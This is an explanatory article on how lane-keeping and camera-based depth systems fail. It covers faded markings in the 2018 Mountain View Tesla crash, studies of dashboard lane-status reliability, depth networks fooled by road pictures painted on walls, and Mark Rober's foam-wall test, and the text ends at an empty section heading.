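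### What NTSB could not establish about the paint

Four days after the crash, investigators drove past the site at the same time of day and saw that the gore's right-hand line had faded along its first half, where the Tesla had turned left. The left-hand line was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane line, picked up the stronger line on the far side of the gore, or done both.

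The sun was also shining towards the camera, 6 degrees to the left of its line of sight and about 26 degrees above the horizon. The NTSB could not determine how much this affected the camera. The investigators saw only minor glare and could readily see the lines. They attributed the steering error to limitations of Tesla's vision software, but could not find the exact reason for it.

The car had probably made the same mistake before. Its driver had complained to family and a friend that Autopilot steered towards this gore, and the NTSB found that Autosteer had turned left in what appeared to be the same area on two earlier commutes, on February 27 and March 19. Both times the driver steered back within two seconds. The repetition suggests a lasting cause in the scene. Worn paint could explain it, but so could the morning sun, since he drove to work at about the same time each day.

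The board concluded that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations" and the driver not responding. It attributed his lack of response to distraction, likely from a game on his phone, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. The probable cause statement does not mention worn paint.

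The driver had a game open on his phone, and the steering wheel registered no force from his hands in the last six seconds. Autopilot had alerted him to hold the wheel earlier in the trip, but not in the final 15 minutes. On that kind of road, the software allowed three minutes without detecting hands on the wheel before its first alert.

NTSB concluded that the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived if the crash attenuator, a device that telescopes to absorb an impact, had been working. It stood in front of the concrete barrier. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota Prius had hit the attenuator at more than 120 km/h and crushed it, and the Prius's driver survived. The highway patrol failed to report the damage. The state transportation department discovered it eight days after the Prius crash but had not yet replaced the device when the Tesla crashed.

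### What changed after the crash

Tesla had already written software to recognise faded markings better. It began sending the update to cars on March 14, nine days before the crash, and tried 13 times to install it on this one. Each attempt failed because of a poor connection.

In June 2018 Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands were off the wheel when the car detected an unusual lane line, or when it found no valid lane and had no vehicle ahead to follow. Tesla also added a warning and heavy braking for some unidentified objects in the car's path. The NTSB did not know whether any of these changes would have prevented the crash.

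California repainted the lines and, in July, added chevrons to the gore. Tesla told the NTSB that chevrons would not have changed how the Autosteer software installed at the time behaved, but might help later versions. The crash is therefore evidence about one car's software in early 2018, and newer Teslas may respond differently to the same gore.

### Recording lane keeping in newer cars

Lane keeping assist has since spread to 86.3% of model-year 2023 vehicles in the United States. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) gives this figure and examines how well such systems work on real roads. The researchers studied ordinary production cars using driver assistance and counted continuous lane centring as lane keeping assist.

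The recordings come from a public dataset described in *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025). It holds 389.1 hours of driving in 62 vehicle models. Three drivers recorded 323 of those hours in rental vehicles of 19 models, mostly around Tampa, Florida, on routes the team picked for sharp bends, poor markings and other difficulties. Users of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, contributed the rest.

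Each car carried a windscreen camera unit that ran openpilot without letting it steer. The unit also read the car's internal messages, which showed whether lane keeping was active and, in some models, whether the car detected each line. Openpilot separately estimated where the lines were, with a measure of confidence. An AI model, GPT-4o, then labelled the video for weather, light and the condition of the markings. In a sample of 2,000 images, its labels matched human ones more than 94% of the time. When they differed, GPT-4o tended to rate conditions as worse.

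The team counted a failure whenever lane keeping disengaged or the car strayed more than 25 centimetres from the centre of its lane. Disengagements and deviations above 65 centimetres counted as critical. On nearly straight roads with clear lines and good visibility, the cars stayed within about 20 centimetres of the centre.

### Failures of perception, planning and control

The researchers sorted the failures by the part of the system that went wrong, and some were failures of perception. On white pavement with white lines, one car drifted 40 centimetres to the right and then 80 to the left as a large truck was passing on that side. An earlier paper on the dataset, also titled *OpenLKA* (2025), describes a car that detected neither edge line because both had worn away. At one point it was 80 centimetres off centre. For a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane, that leaves 10 centimetres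 before the wheels reach the line.

In other cases the planning software mishandled the lines. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected them clearly at a merge, but moved 40 centimetres left as the right side of the lane changed, and then disengaged. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split off. Wang and colleagues suspect that Ford's software follows whichever line continues on the same course.

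The earlier paper also describes an error similar to the one in Mountain View. Where the right-hand line split at an exit, the detection probability for that line fell below 0.2 and the car veered right. It would probably have taken the ramp if the driver had not intervened.

The third group were failures of control, in which the car couldn't steer sharply enough. On a tight left-hand bend, an Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 metres to the right. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause was a safety limit on steering force or on how fast the steering can turn. Across many bends, they fitted this line to the cars' positions:

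*d* = −8.327*κ* + 0.214

Here *d* is the distance from the lane's centre in metres and *κ* is the curvature, which is 1 divided by the bend's radius in metres. The minus sign means cars drift towards the outside of the bend. A radius of 100 metres adds about 8 centimetres of drift, and a very tight 20-metre radius adds about 42. The line accounts for about two-thirds of the variation (*R*² = 0.673). Skilled human drivers in the recordings tended to move slightly towards the inside instead. New paint would not prevent this kind of drift, so a failure on a worn bend is weak evidence that the worn paint caused it.

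### How much of the blame belongs to faded lines

Faded markings, low contrast and sharp curves were the most common factors in the recorded failures. Fading was especially harmful when combined with poor light, bad weather or a complicated road layout. In the dataset paper, Wang and colleagues attribute more than 60% of disengagements to visibility problems, which include faded lines and poor contrast.

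These shares don't measure how much fading raises the risk. If fading had no effect but 40% of the driving took place on faded lines, about 40% of the failures would still occur there. Wang and colleagues partly address this by training two machine-learning models to tell normal driving from deviations and disengagements. Curvature and lane markings were the strongest predictors. The risk of deviation rose considerably on bends with a radius below about 170 metres.

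The measurements are also weak because openpilot estimates the car's position from the same lines that the car is following. Where the paint is nearly gone, an apparent deviation may partly be an error in that estimate. Video and recorded disengagements provide a check on the worst cases, but small deviations on very worn roads are uncertain.

These failures are consistent with the tests by Pike and colleagues, in which better markings did not change the lane keeping of four production cars. Most markings in those tests were already easy to detect, while the Tampa drivers deliberately looked for bad ones.

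### Checking the dashboard without knowing the truth

Drivers can't see what the camera detects, so their main clue is the lane symbol on the dashboard, which shows whether the car has found the lines. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how far drivers can trust this symbol.

The researchers started with the part of OpenLKA that collects difficult driving. Only 16 of its 41 models broadcast the lane status in a form they could decode, and 13 remained after they removed unreliable recordings. The final sample was 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of driving in cars from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda.

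Nobody had a record of whether the lines were truly detectable in each second. Yang and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers sometimes have to judge several imperfect tests for a disease without a definitive diagnosis. They treated each second as either degraded or not, and used three yes-or-no signals as tests for it:

- The car's lane status read "not detected".
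- Openpilot's confidence in the lane line was below 0.5.
- The driver steered unusually hard within the next three seconds.

Each signal has a sensitivity, the share of degraded seconds it catches, and a specificity, the share of other seconds in which it correctly stays off. Three signals therefore have six unknowns, and the overall share of degraded seconds is a seventh. Three yes-or-no signals can combine in eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so any seven of them determine the eighth. Seven frequencies are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns if the signals' errors are independent.

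For example, the status might read "not detected" while openpilot's confidence is low and the driver does not steer hard. The model gives the probability of this pattern as

*π*·*a*₁·*a*₂·(1 − *a*₃) + (1 − *π*)·(1 − *b*₁)·(1 − *b*₂)·*b*₃

where *π* is the share of degraded seconds, *a* is each signal's sensitivity and *b* is its specificity, numbered in the order of the list. With the study's estimates (*π* = 0.13; sensitivities of 0.47, 0.80 and 0.29; specificities of 0.84, 0.99 and 0.94), the pattern should appear in about 3.6% of seconds. About 96% of those would be degraded. The fitting program adjusts the seven unknowns until the predicted frequencies of all eight patterns match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

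### What the lane status missed

By this estimate, the dashboard status was "not detected" in only 47% of degraded seconds (95% confidence interval: 34% to 62%), while openpilot's confidence was low in 80% of them. A simpler count that leaves out the driver's steering gives a similar figure, with the status "not detected" in 45% of the seconds when openpilot's confidence was low.

Yang and colleagues also looked at episodes of low confidence lasting at least two seconds. In half of them, the status never changed to "not detected". When it did change, it usually did so immediately, so missing reports were more common than late ones.

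| | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Seconds of driving | 16,605 | 18,744 | 4,451 |
| Degraded seconds shown as "not detected" | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Low-confidence episodes with no "not detected" report | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Seconds per hour with status "detected" but low openpilot confidence | 271 | 209 | 37 |

Honda's figures suggest that more complete reporting is possible, but the table is not a fair ranking of brands. The cars drove different routes, and Honda's results come from 80 one-minute clips of a single model. The signals also differ, since Toyota broadcasts a distinct display state while Honda broadcasts a probability, which the researchers counted as "not detected" below 0.5. They used the same cut-off for openpilot, which may have increased the agreement between Honda and openpilot.

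The status also gave false alarms. Only 30% of its "not detected" reports came in degraded seconds, and the share would probably be lower on ordinary roads, where degraded seconds are rarer. Drivers who often see a lost-lane symbol on a well-marked road may learn to ignore it or turn the function off.

### When nobody is correcting the steering

A missing report matters most when the driver is relying on the car to steer. Yang and colleagues call a second of driving "silent" when the status reads "detected" but openpilot's confidence is low. They used the force on the steering wheel to judge whether the driver was in control over the next three seconds. The driver was in control for 78% of silent seconds, most often while taking a sharp turn at low speed.

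The other 22% came to 48 seconds per hour of driving, about two-thirds of them on straight roads. In the three seconds that followed, the car's sideways position varied more than it did after seconds when both systems detected the lane. The median standard deviation was 12.2 centimetres, compared with 4.2. Adjusting for speed, road curvature and vehicle model reduced the difference to 5.4 centimetres, which the researchers describe as about 60% more variation. The car moved sideways by more than half a metre in 46% of these three-second windows, compared with 6% of those after both systems detected the lane.

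Some of that movement may be measurement noise. The researchers measured sideways position with openpilot, whose readings are noisier when its confidence is low, as it is by definition in every silent second. They point out that the difference is just as large in daylight and on clear markings, but this is only partly reassuring because openpilot's confidence in the lines was still low in those seconds. As a next step, they propose using precise satellite positioning matched to a detailed map, which could settle the question.

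The 47% figure has a similar weakness. The model's "degraded" state follows openpilot's confidence closely, so the study mostly compares one camera system with another. If a shadow or worn line causes both to fail at once, their errors are not independent, and their agreement will inflate the model's estimate of their accuracy. Yang and colleagues refitted the model with several assumed levels of shared error and obtained sensitivities of 39% to 45%. If the cameras tend to fail together, the true figure is probably below 47%. But openpilot's confidence may also drop on a line that the car's own camera detects correctly, and only human review of the scenes could show how often this happens.

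### Fading had no consistent effect on the status

Across all the cars, the odds of a "not detected" status were almost the same on faded lines as on clear ones (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.53 to 1.87). A trustworthy status should read "not detected" more often as paint fades.

That average combines opposite results from different makes. On faded lines, the share of "not detected" seconds rose from 14% to 23% for Hyundai and from 5% to 9% for Honda, but fell from 31% to 21% for Toyota. Vehicle model alone predicted the status nearly as well as vehicle model and driving conditions together.

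Part of the explanation may be how long each outage lasts. A car that loses the lane once every 100 seconds of detection and takes 10 seconds to find it again will show "not detected" about 9% of the time, as will a car that loses the lane twice as often but recovers in 5 seconds. On faded lines, Toyota's status dropped out about as often as on clear ones but seemed to recover faster, while Hyundai's median outage grew from 5 seconds to 14. The differences in recovery rate were not statistically significant, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

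Openpilot's confidence was not much better as a gauge of wear. It was low in 13% of seconds on faded lines and 8% on clear ones, but that difference was not statistically significant either after adjustment for other conditions. The study is good evidence that drivers cannot rely on the lane status, but it provides little evidence of how much worn paint contributes to the problem.

### Warnings in the manual and on the screen

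Tesla had warned owners about worn lines before the Mountain View crash. To enable Autosteer, a driver had to accept an on-screen notice that the feature should not be used where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". The 2017 Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot's features, including one never to depend on Autosteer to determine the right path.

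The software did not enforce the advice. Drivers could turn on Autopilot wherever it detected lane markings, even faded ones. In 2017 the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five described the steps they were taking. Tesla told investigators that the driver decides where the system is acceptable to use.

That leaves the driver to judge whether the paint is good enough for a camera. In Mountain View a person could easily see the lines, so even a driver who remembered the notice might have thought the lines were good enough. The instruction to hold the wheel is more useful because it doesn't depend on judging the paint. According to the NTSB, most manufacturers' manuals include it.

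### Disengaging, warning or continuing

When a car can no longer detect a lane line, its software can disengage, warn the driver or keep steering on the remaining evidence. Disengaging prevents the software from steering by a wrong estimate of the lane, but leaves the car without steering if the driver isn't ready. The NTSB cites a government review of crashes in which drivers usually had less than three seconds to notice the danger and react.

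A warning gives the driver back some of that time if it comes when the line disappears. Timers that only check for hands on the wheel are too slow. Even after Tesla shortened its timer in June 2018, a driver at 145 km/h could go 10 seconds without holding the wheel before an alert, and European rules at the time of the NTSB's report allowed 15. The Tesla in Mountain View turned towards the gore 5.9 seconds before it crashed. The alert for unusual or missing lines that Tesla added afterwards is better, but it has to be accurate. If every "not detected" report in Yang and colleagues' data had set off a chime, most chimes would have been false alarms.

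A car can reasonably keep steering through a gap of about a second, or where the other line is still clear, as the Ford seems to have done. Continuing for longer without telling the driver is dangerous. A sensible system would bridge short gaps, warn immediately if the line doesn't return, and avoid speeding up while the line is missing. It would disengage only after the driver took hold of the wheel, and slow to a stop if the driver never did. In 2018, Autosteer already slowed the car to a stop if the driver ignored repeated alerts.

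None of this helps if the software detects the wrong line with high confidence. If Autosteer mistook the far side of the gore for the edge of its lane, it would not have registered a missing line. Catching that error takes a separate check, such as a map or a test of the lane's shape, or a driver who is watching the road.

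## Why a picture of a road can be read as open road

A mural of a road can have crisp lane lines, which a lane detector may find with high confidence. To avoid a crash, the car's software must also determine that the lines are on a wall 50 metres ahead. One common method is monocular depth estimation, in which a neural network uses images from a single camera to estimate the distance to the surface shown in each pixel.

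### Distance clues in a single image

An object's apparent size gives its distance if the software knows how big such objects are. An object *H* metres tall that covers *h* pixels is at a distance of

*Z* = *f·H*/*h*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall that covers 30 pixels is 50 metres away. But a half-size picture of a car, 25 metres away, would also cover 30 pixels.

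The point where an object meets the ground is a more general clue to its distance. On a flat road, the distance to that point is *f* times the camera's height, divided by the point's distance below the horizon in pixels. This ground formula, which also places lane paint, works even for unfamiliar objects, but only if the software can find the object's base.

Perspective also gives clues to depth. Parallel lines converge with distance, textures look finer, and near objects hide parts of those behind them. A painting or photograph can reproduce all of these clues, so a single image cannot rule out that the scene is a flat picture. A network trained on ordinary driving will tend to interpret the scene as open road because its training data contains far more roads than murals.

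### A surface that hides its own base

Van Dijk and de Croon tested which clues networks use to judge distance in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (2019). They pasted cars into street images from KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings, and moved each car up the image, shrank it, or did both, as if it were up to three times as far away. All four networks they tested estimated the new distance roughly correctly when a car moved without shrinking, but their estimates didn't change when it shrank without moving. The networks were judging distance from where the car touched the road, not from its size.

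The researchers then examined how one of the networks, MonoDepth, detected objects. It missed a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road, assigning them the same depth as flat asphalt. It still detected a car with its middle cut out, but not one without its side and bottom edges. The most important feature seemed to be a dark band along the bottom, like the shadow under a car. A black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error below 10%, while a white edge didn't work. When the researchers added shadows under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

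A wall with a road painted on it may have no such edge. If the painted asphalt continues the real asphalt without a visible break, a network like MonoDepth has no contact point to use and may treat the picture as more ground. Suppose the painted horizon is 1.3 metres up the wall, the same height as the camera. On a level road, it will line up with the true horizon from any distance. When the car is 50 metres away, the ground formula gives the correct distance for the foot of the wall. But a spot 1.17 metres up the wall appears only 2.6 pixels below the horizon, so the formula places it at 500 metres. The distance estimates increase smoothly up the wall, with no jump to reveal it.

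Networks have improved since 2019. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats the tests on a newer network, DPT, which relied less on the contact point, made some use of size, and detected the fridge without a shadow. DPT's more varied training images may explain the improvement better than its design does.

Illusions still mislead the latest networks. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) reports tests on 404 images of illusions. Apple's DepthPro failed on 27.5% of them, the three sizes of Depth Anything V2 on between 28% and 36%, and the smallest version of its successor, Depth Anything 3, on 68%. A network's size did not predict how well it would do, even though the largest had 38 times as many parameters as the smallest.

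The picture doesn't have to look like a road. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, computed abstract patterns to make a network estimate a distance of either 3 or 150 metres wherever the pattern appeared. The patterns worked well on one network and less well on another, and they also had an effect when printed and placed in real scenes.

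### What the wall looks like from a moving car

Video contains information that a single frame lacks. As a car drives forward, the image spreads outwards from the point the car is heading for. A stationary object *X* metres to the side of the car's path and *Z* metres ahead appears *x* = *f·X*/*Z* pixels from that point, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. As the car approaches at speed *v*, *x* grows by *x·v*/*Z* pixels per second. The relative rate of expansion is therefore *v*/*Z*, whatever the object is and however far it is to the side.

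Suppose a car is driving at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) towards a wall 50 metres away, and the wall shows a road that seems to recede to 500 metres. Every part of the picture expands in the camera's view as fast as an object 50 metres away would, including the parts that look 500 metres away.

| | Picture on a wall at 50 m | Real scenery at 500 m |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion per second | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| Speed of a point 100 pixels from the centre | 36 pixels/s | 3.6 pixels/s |
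| Growth in the next half second | 22% | 1.8% |
| Time to reach it at constant speed | 2.8 s | 28 s |

The time to reach the wall is 1 divided by the expansion rate, so the software can calculate it without knowing the car's speed, the distance or what the picture shows. The pattern of movement also shows that the surface is flat, because everything on the wall expands at the same rate, while on a real road near points expand faster than far ones.

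Software could also detect the wall by comparing a single-image network's estimates over time. When the car is 50 metres from the wall, the ground formula calculates a distance of 500 metres to the spot 1.17 metres up the wall. When the car is 25 metres away, the formula gives 250 metres. The spot appears to have come 250 metres closer while the car drove only 25 metres, which is impossible for a stationary object.

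The software has little time to recognise a wall painted to look like a road. According to the stopping formula from NIST's researchers, a car at 40 mph with a one-second reaction time needs about 40 metres to stop on dry asphalt. If the car is 50 metres from the wall, that leaves 10 metres, or just under 0.6 seconds, to recognise it. On wet asphalt the car needs about 84 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall if it is still at full speed 50 metres away.

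### Why a network may not use the motion

A single-image network processes each frame separately, so it cannot measure how objects expand from one frame to the next. Software that runs after it could compare its depth estimates across frames, but they may be too unsteady to compare reliably. According to *FlashDepth* (2025), single-image networks produce flickering, inconsistent depth when applied to video, and relatively few methods estimate video depth in real time as each frame arrives.

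The motion is also hardest to measure where the painted road looks farthest away. The spot that seems to be 500 metres away is so close to the centre of expansion that it moves only about 0.9 pixels a second, while a bump that tilts the camera by 0.1 degrees shifts the whole image by nearly 2 pixels. The edges of the wall move much faster, and the software can correct for the camera's tilt, but it has to combine evidence from the whole surface rather than rely on the distant-looking part alone.

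Training may not teach a network how to judge distance when appearance and motion conflict. On ordinary roads, the two nearly always indicate the same distance, so training includes few conflicts and a network can score well by relying mostly on appearance.

*Less Than Meets the Eye* reports that using real camera movement reduced the median error in locating surfaces for every network tested, for example from 3.45% to 2.12% for the largest version of Depth Anything V2. But the gains may be too small at long range. In *SpatialArena* (2026), all five networks tested on video underestimated distances beyond 20 metres. Those that combined several views did better than one that generated depth from learned video patterns, but still could not recover distant structure accurately.

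### A picture on the back of a moving truck

Suppose the picture is on the back of a truck 30 metres ahead, and both vehicles are travelling at 40 mph. The gap is constant, so nothing in the picture expands. Real scenery 500 metres away would expand by only about 3.6% per second, so the lack of expansion makes the picture look like very distant scenery.

Software that calculates distance from the car's own movement can make this worse. If it assumes that everything else is stationary, it divides the car's speed by the expansion rate, so a rate of zero gives an infinite distance. *StereoDiff* (2025) notes that traditional methods of this kind can reconstruct only stationary scenes, because moving objects violate their geometric assumptions.

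A still picture would nevertheless contain a second clue. When the car is doing 40 mph, real road surface 20 metres ahead appears 65 pixels below the horizon and moves down the image at about 58 pixels a second. The painted road and its lane dashes stay where they are, and the software could use that difference to tell the picture from a real road.

A live video of the road ahead would remove that clue. Some experimental trucks have a camera on the front that feeds a screen on the back. The lane dashes on the screen would stream towards a following car at the truck's speed, which is also the car's, so the road on the screen would move much like a real one. The truck's outline, wheels and shadow would still be visible.

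If the truck then braked, its outline would start to grow. At a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, it would grow at about 17% per second, a strong signal. But this signal appears only once the gap is closing, when the car should already be slowing down.

### What a second camera adds

Two cameras side by side can measure distance without relying on motion. A point appears in slightly different positions in their images, and the difference, called disparity, is

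*D* = *B·f*/*Z*

where *B* is the distance between the cameras. If they are 20 centimetres apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, disparity is 4 pixels for the wall at 50 metres and only 0.4 for real scenery at 500 metres. For the truck at 30 metres it is 6.7 pixels, whether its back carries a still picture or a live video. Both cameras record at the same instant, so it doesn't matter that the truck is moving.

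The difficult part is finding the same point in both images. This is hard on a blank wall, which has no distinctive points, or along a row of identical fence posts, where several points look the same. With glass or a mirror, the software may correctly match points in the scene behind the glass or in the reflection, and so calculate a distance beyond the surface. Stereo networks learn to resolve ambiguous matches partly from context, and a picture of a road provides misleading context. Most stereo networks are also trained on far less varied data than single-image networks, with few examples of glass and mirrors.

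### Testing networks on painted, printed and filmed scenes

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested single-image, stereo and multi-view networks on visual illusions in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*. Their dataset has almost 3,000 scenes and about 180,000 frames, which they round to 200,000. It covers paintings on walls and floors, printed or drawn pictures, videos on screens, holograms, and mirrors or glass.

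Most of the training frames come from web videos, which have no measured distances. The researchers therefore estimated the depth with Depth Anything V2, marked the illusions by hand, and corrected the depth there by assuming that each illusion lay in the same plane as the surface around it. For the test, they recorded 617 frames of 72 real scenes containing paintings, pictures and screens, using a stereo camera and a lidar depth camera fixed together. For transparent surfaces, they used an existing dataset called Booster.

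| Method | Input | Average disparity error, illusions | Pixels wrong by more than 5, illusions | Pixels wrong by more than 5, transparent surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 5.8 pixels | 31% | 51% |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 6.7 pixels | 37% | 50% |
| VGGT | Several views | 6.2 pixels | 37% | 56% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 1.6 pixels | 3% | 47% |
| Yao and colleagues' model | Stereo pair | 1.8 pixels | 4% | 36% |

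The researchers conclude that illusions fool all three kinds of network, but the kind of illusion matters. RAFT-Stereo handled flat pictures well but failed on glass. A matt picture of a road has plenty of detail to match, so it should be one of the easier illusions for a stereo network.

*Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from a smaller test, which used photographs of 26 scenes with flat patterns that looked like holes or see-through surfaces. Single-image networks had average relative errors of 21% to 53%, depending on the network and on how the researchers scaled its output. RAFT-Stereo, which uses two images, had an error of 5%.

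These results may not fully apply to roads, because Yao and colleagues' real scenes were mostly table-tops and indoor walls, where disparities are large. In the 20-centimetre example above, an error of 1.6 pixels would make a wall at 50 metres seem 83 metres away. That is a serious error, although the wall would still seem far closer than the 500 metres in the picture.

### Why several views did not help

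DUSt3R and VGGT did about as badly on the flat illusions as Depth Anything V2, even though they can combine several views. But Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) found in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* that both networks do learn some geometry, matching points between images and encoding the rule that a point in one image must lie along a particular line in the other. When the researchers disabled just four of VGGT's matching components in one layer, its estimate of the camera positions became much worse.

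But VGGT can also match parts of an object that are hidden in one of two images. When Bratulić and colleagues covered such parts, about half of the components that had matched them still pointed to the right places. This makes the network robust when something blocks the view, but it also shows that the network can produce matches from patterns learned in training. On a picture of a road, those patterns could outweigh the measured geometry. Yao and colleagues likewise attribute the two networks' failures to a strong bias towards single-image clues.

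### Deciding when to trust each source of depth

Yao and colleagues' remedy combines stereo with single-image depth and estimates where stereo is reliable. One part of their model calculates disparity from the two images, while Depth Anything V2 estimates depth from the left one. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, receives the left image, both results and a prompt about mirrors, glass and other reflective or transparent objects. Another network turns the vision-language model's output into a confidence map for the stereo result. The full model then scales the single-image depth to fit the stereo measurements, using areas of high confidence, and merges the two.

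On transparent surfaces, this cut the share of badly wrong pixels to 36%, from 46% for the best ordinary stereo network. On paintings, pictures and screens it did no better than ordinary stereo, so most of the protection against a road painted on a wall comes from the second camera. The vision-language model also adds a lot of computation, a drawback in a car that has a fraction of a second to react.

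Bartolomei and colleagues combine the same two sources without a vision-language model. During training, they corrupt parts of either the stereo matches or the single-image information so that the network learns to rely on whichever source is still reliable. On their own illusions, their model had an error of 3.5%, compared with 5% for RAFT-Stereo. On Booster, it cut the share of pixels with disparity errors above 2 pixels from 18% to 9%.

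### Teaching a single-image network to keep flat surfaces flat

In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) tried to fix single-image networks without adding a camera. They collected 468 photographs of street art, murals, advertisements and similar illusions, and outlined each illusion by hand, leaving out any real people or objects on top of it. They cropped each photograph in four ways, which gave 1,872 pairs, each with a full image and a close-up.

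The photographs came without distance measurements, so the researchers scored the shape of the estimated surface. For three neighbouring depth values *a*, *b* and *c*, they calculated the second difference, *a* − 2*b* + *c*. This is zero on an evenly sloping surface, with values such as 10, 12 and 14, but not at a false bump or hole, where values of 10, 14 and 12 would give −6. One score adds up the largest of these differences inside each illusion, and another measures how much the result changes between the full image and the close-up.

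All the networks tested produced false shapes. In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly treated a painted stretch of road as flat in the full image but produced obstacles in the close-up. This could matter to an approaching car, because as it gets closer, the wall hides more of the surroundings that might reveal the illusion. A wall 10 metres wide is 200 pixels across at 50 metres and 1,000 at 10 metres.

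As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small add-on, about 1.2% of the size of Depth Anything V2. Inside the outlined illusions, the training penalised false bumps and pulled the predicted depth towards simple surfaces fitted to the surrounding area. Elsewhere, it pushed the adapted network to match the original. They also mixed in ordinary street photographs so that the network would not learn to flatten everything.

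On photographs held back from training, the false-shape score fell by 94% and the context score by 87%. The training directly penalises false shapes, so a large improvement on that score was likely. The result on Yao and colleagues' illusions, which the network had not trained on, is more convincing. Its average disparity error there was 1.75 pixels, compared with 5.8 for the original Depth Anything V2, and was close to that of the stereo networks.

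The researchers also showed why a low false-shape score is not enough. When they retrained the network's main image-processing part without these safeguards, the score fell further. But on a separate set of ordinary images, the network's accuracy at judging which of two points was closer dropped to 59%, little better than guessing, compared with 96% with the safeguards.

The remedy only partly solves the problem for a car approaching a painted wall. The test on Yao and colleagues' illusions set the overall scale of the network's depth using the true measurements, which a car doesn't have, so the adapted network might recognise the wall as flat but still misjudge its distance. Only about 8% of the collected photographs resembled billboards or advertisements, while 40% showed art on pavements and other walkways, where the usual danger is braking for a hole that isn't there. Nguyen and colleagues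 also haven't tested whether the adapted network flattens real potholes, kerbs or speed bumps.

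## Tests with road pictures on walls, trucks and billboards

The depth networks in those experiments did not control a car. In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, set up a foam wall across a road, printed to match the view behind it. He drove a Tesla Model Y toward the wall at 40 mph (64 km/h) with Autopilot on, and the car went through it without braking. A Lexus with lidar stopped before reaching the wall.

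### What Rober tested

The wall was the last of six tests. In the other five, a child-sized mannequin stood in the road, ran out into the road, or stood in fog, heavy rain or bright light. According to SlashGear's *Tesla Goes Up Against A Road Runner-Style Painted Wall*, the Tesla hit the standing mannequin when only automatic emergency braking was on. With Autopilot on, it stopped for the standing and running mannequins and in bright light, but not in fog or rain. The Lexus passed all the tests.

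Glon reports in *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test* (2025) that Rober ran the wall test in broad daylight, without rain or fog, and that the wall stretched across the whole road. Poor visibility therefore doesn't explain the crash.

Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* quotes Rober's explanation. A lidar produces a point cloud, a set of measured positions in space, and the wall appears in it whatever is printed on the surface. This describes the sensor correctly, but the two cars also had different software, and the Lexus was a prototype. Its stop shows what lidar makes possible, but a car on sale may behave differently.

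### Objections and replies

Tesla's supporters objected that Rober had used Autopilot and not Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is newer and more capable. Hawkins replies in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird* that FSD relies on the same cameras and could have made the same error. But better software might detect the wall with the same cameras, because the way a flat wall expands in the camera's view reveals its distance. Only a test of FSD could show whether it detects the wall.

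Rober's title, "Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?", was also misleading, since Autopilot and FSD were both Level 2 systems.

Critics also objected that Autopilot had switched off before the crash. Tangermann reports in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* that the YouTuber Kevin Paffrath accused Rober of disengaging it. Rober then published raw footage and wrote that Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before impact, although his feet were not on the pedals. Some critics suspected that his hands on the steering wheel had caused the disengagement.

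Whatever the cause, the disengagement came too late to explain the crash. If the video ran at 30 frames a second, the 17 frames lasted 0.57 seconds. In the raw footage, Rober turned Autopilot on at 42 mph, and at that speed the car would travel about 11 metres in that time. It would need about 24 metres to stop on dry asphalt, even with no reaction time, according to the stopping formula from NIST's researchers, so Autopilot should have started braking well before it disengaged.

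Late disengagement is also common in Autopilot crashes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, examined 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles and found that Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than a second before impact. Hawkins reports that the agency found no evidence for some critics' view that Tesla designed it this way to avoid blame, and that Tesla counts any crash within five seconds of disengagement as an Autopilot crash.

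The involvement of Luminar, which makes lidar sensors, is a more serious concern. The company supplied the Lexus, its logo appears throughout the video, and it promoted the video on its website for a time. Its share price rose 65% in the following week, according to Electrek's *Everyone’s missing the point of the Tesla Vision vs. LiDAR*. In his notes to the video, Rober thanks Luminar for the car but adds that "no compensation was given". Even without payment, Luminar had an interest in the result, and no independent party chose the test conditions. But the Tesla was Rober's own, and Luminar's interest doesn't explain why the car failed to brake.

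Rober also used several takes. He turned on Autopilot at 39 mph in the published video and at 42 mph in the raw footage. Hawkins points out that the car left a cartoon-shaped hole, which suggests that someone had cut the foam in advance. The video is still good evidence that the Tesla could fail, though these problems make it a poor record of how often it would.

### The same test on newer Teslas

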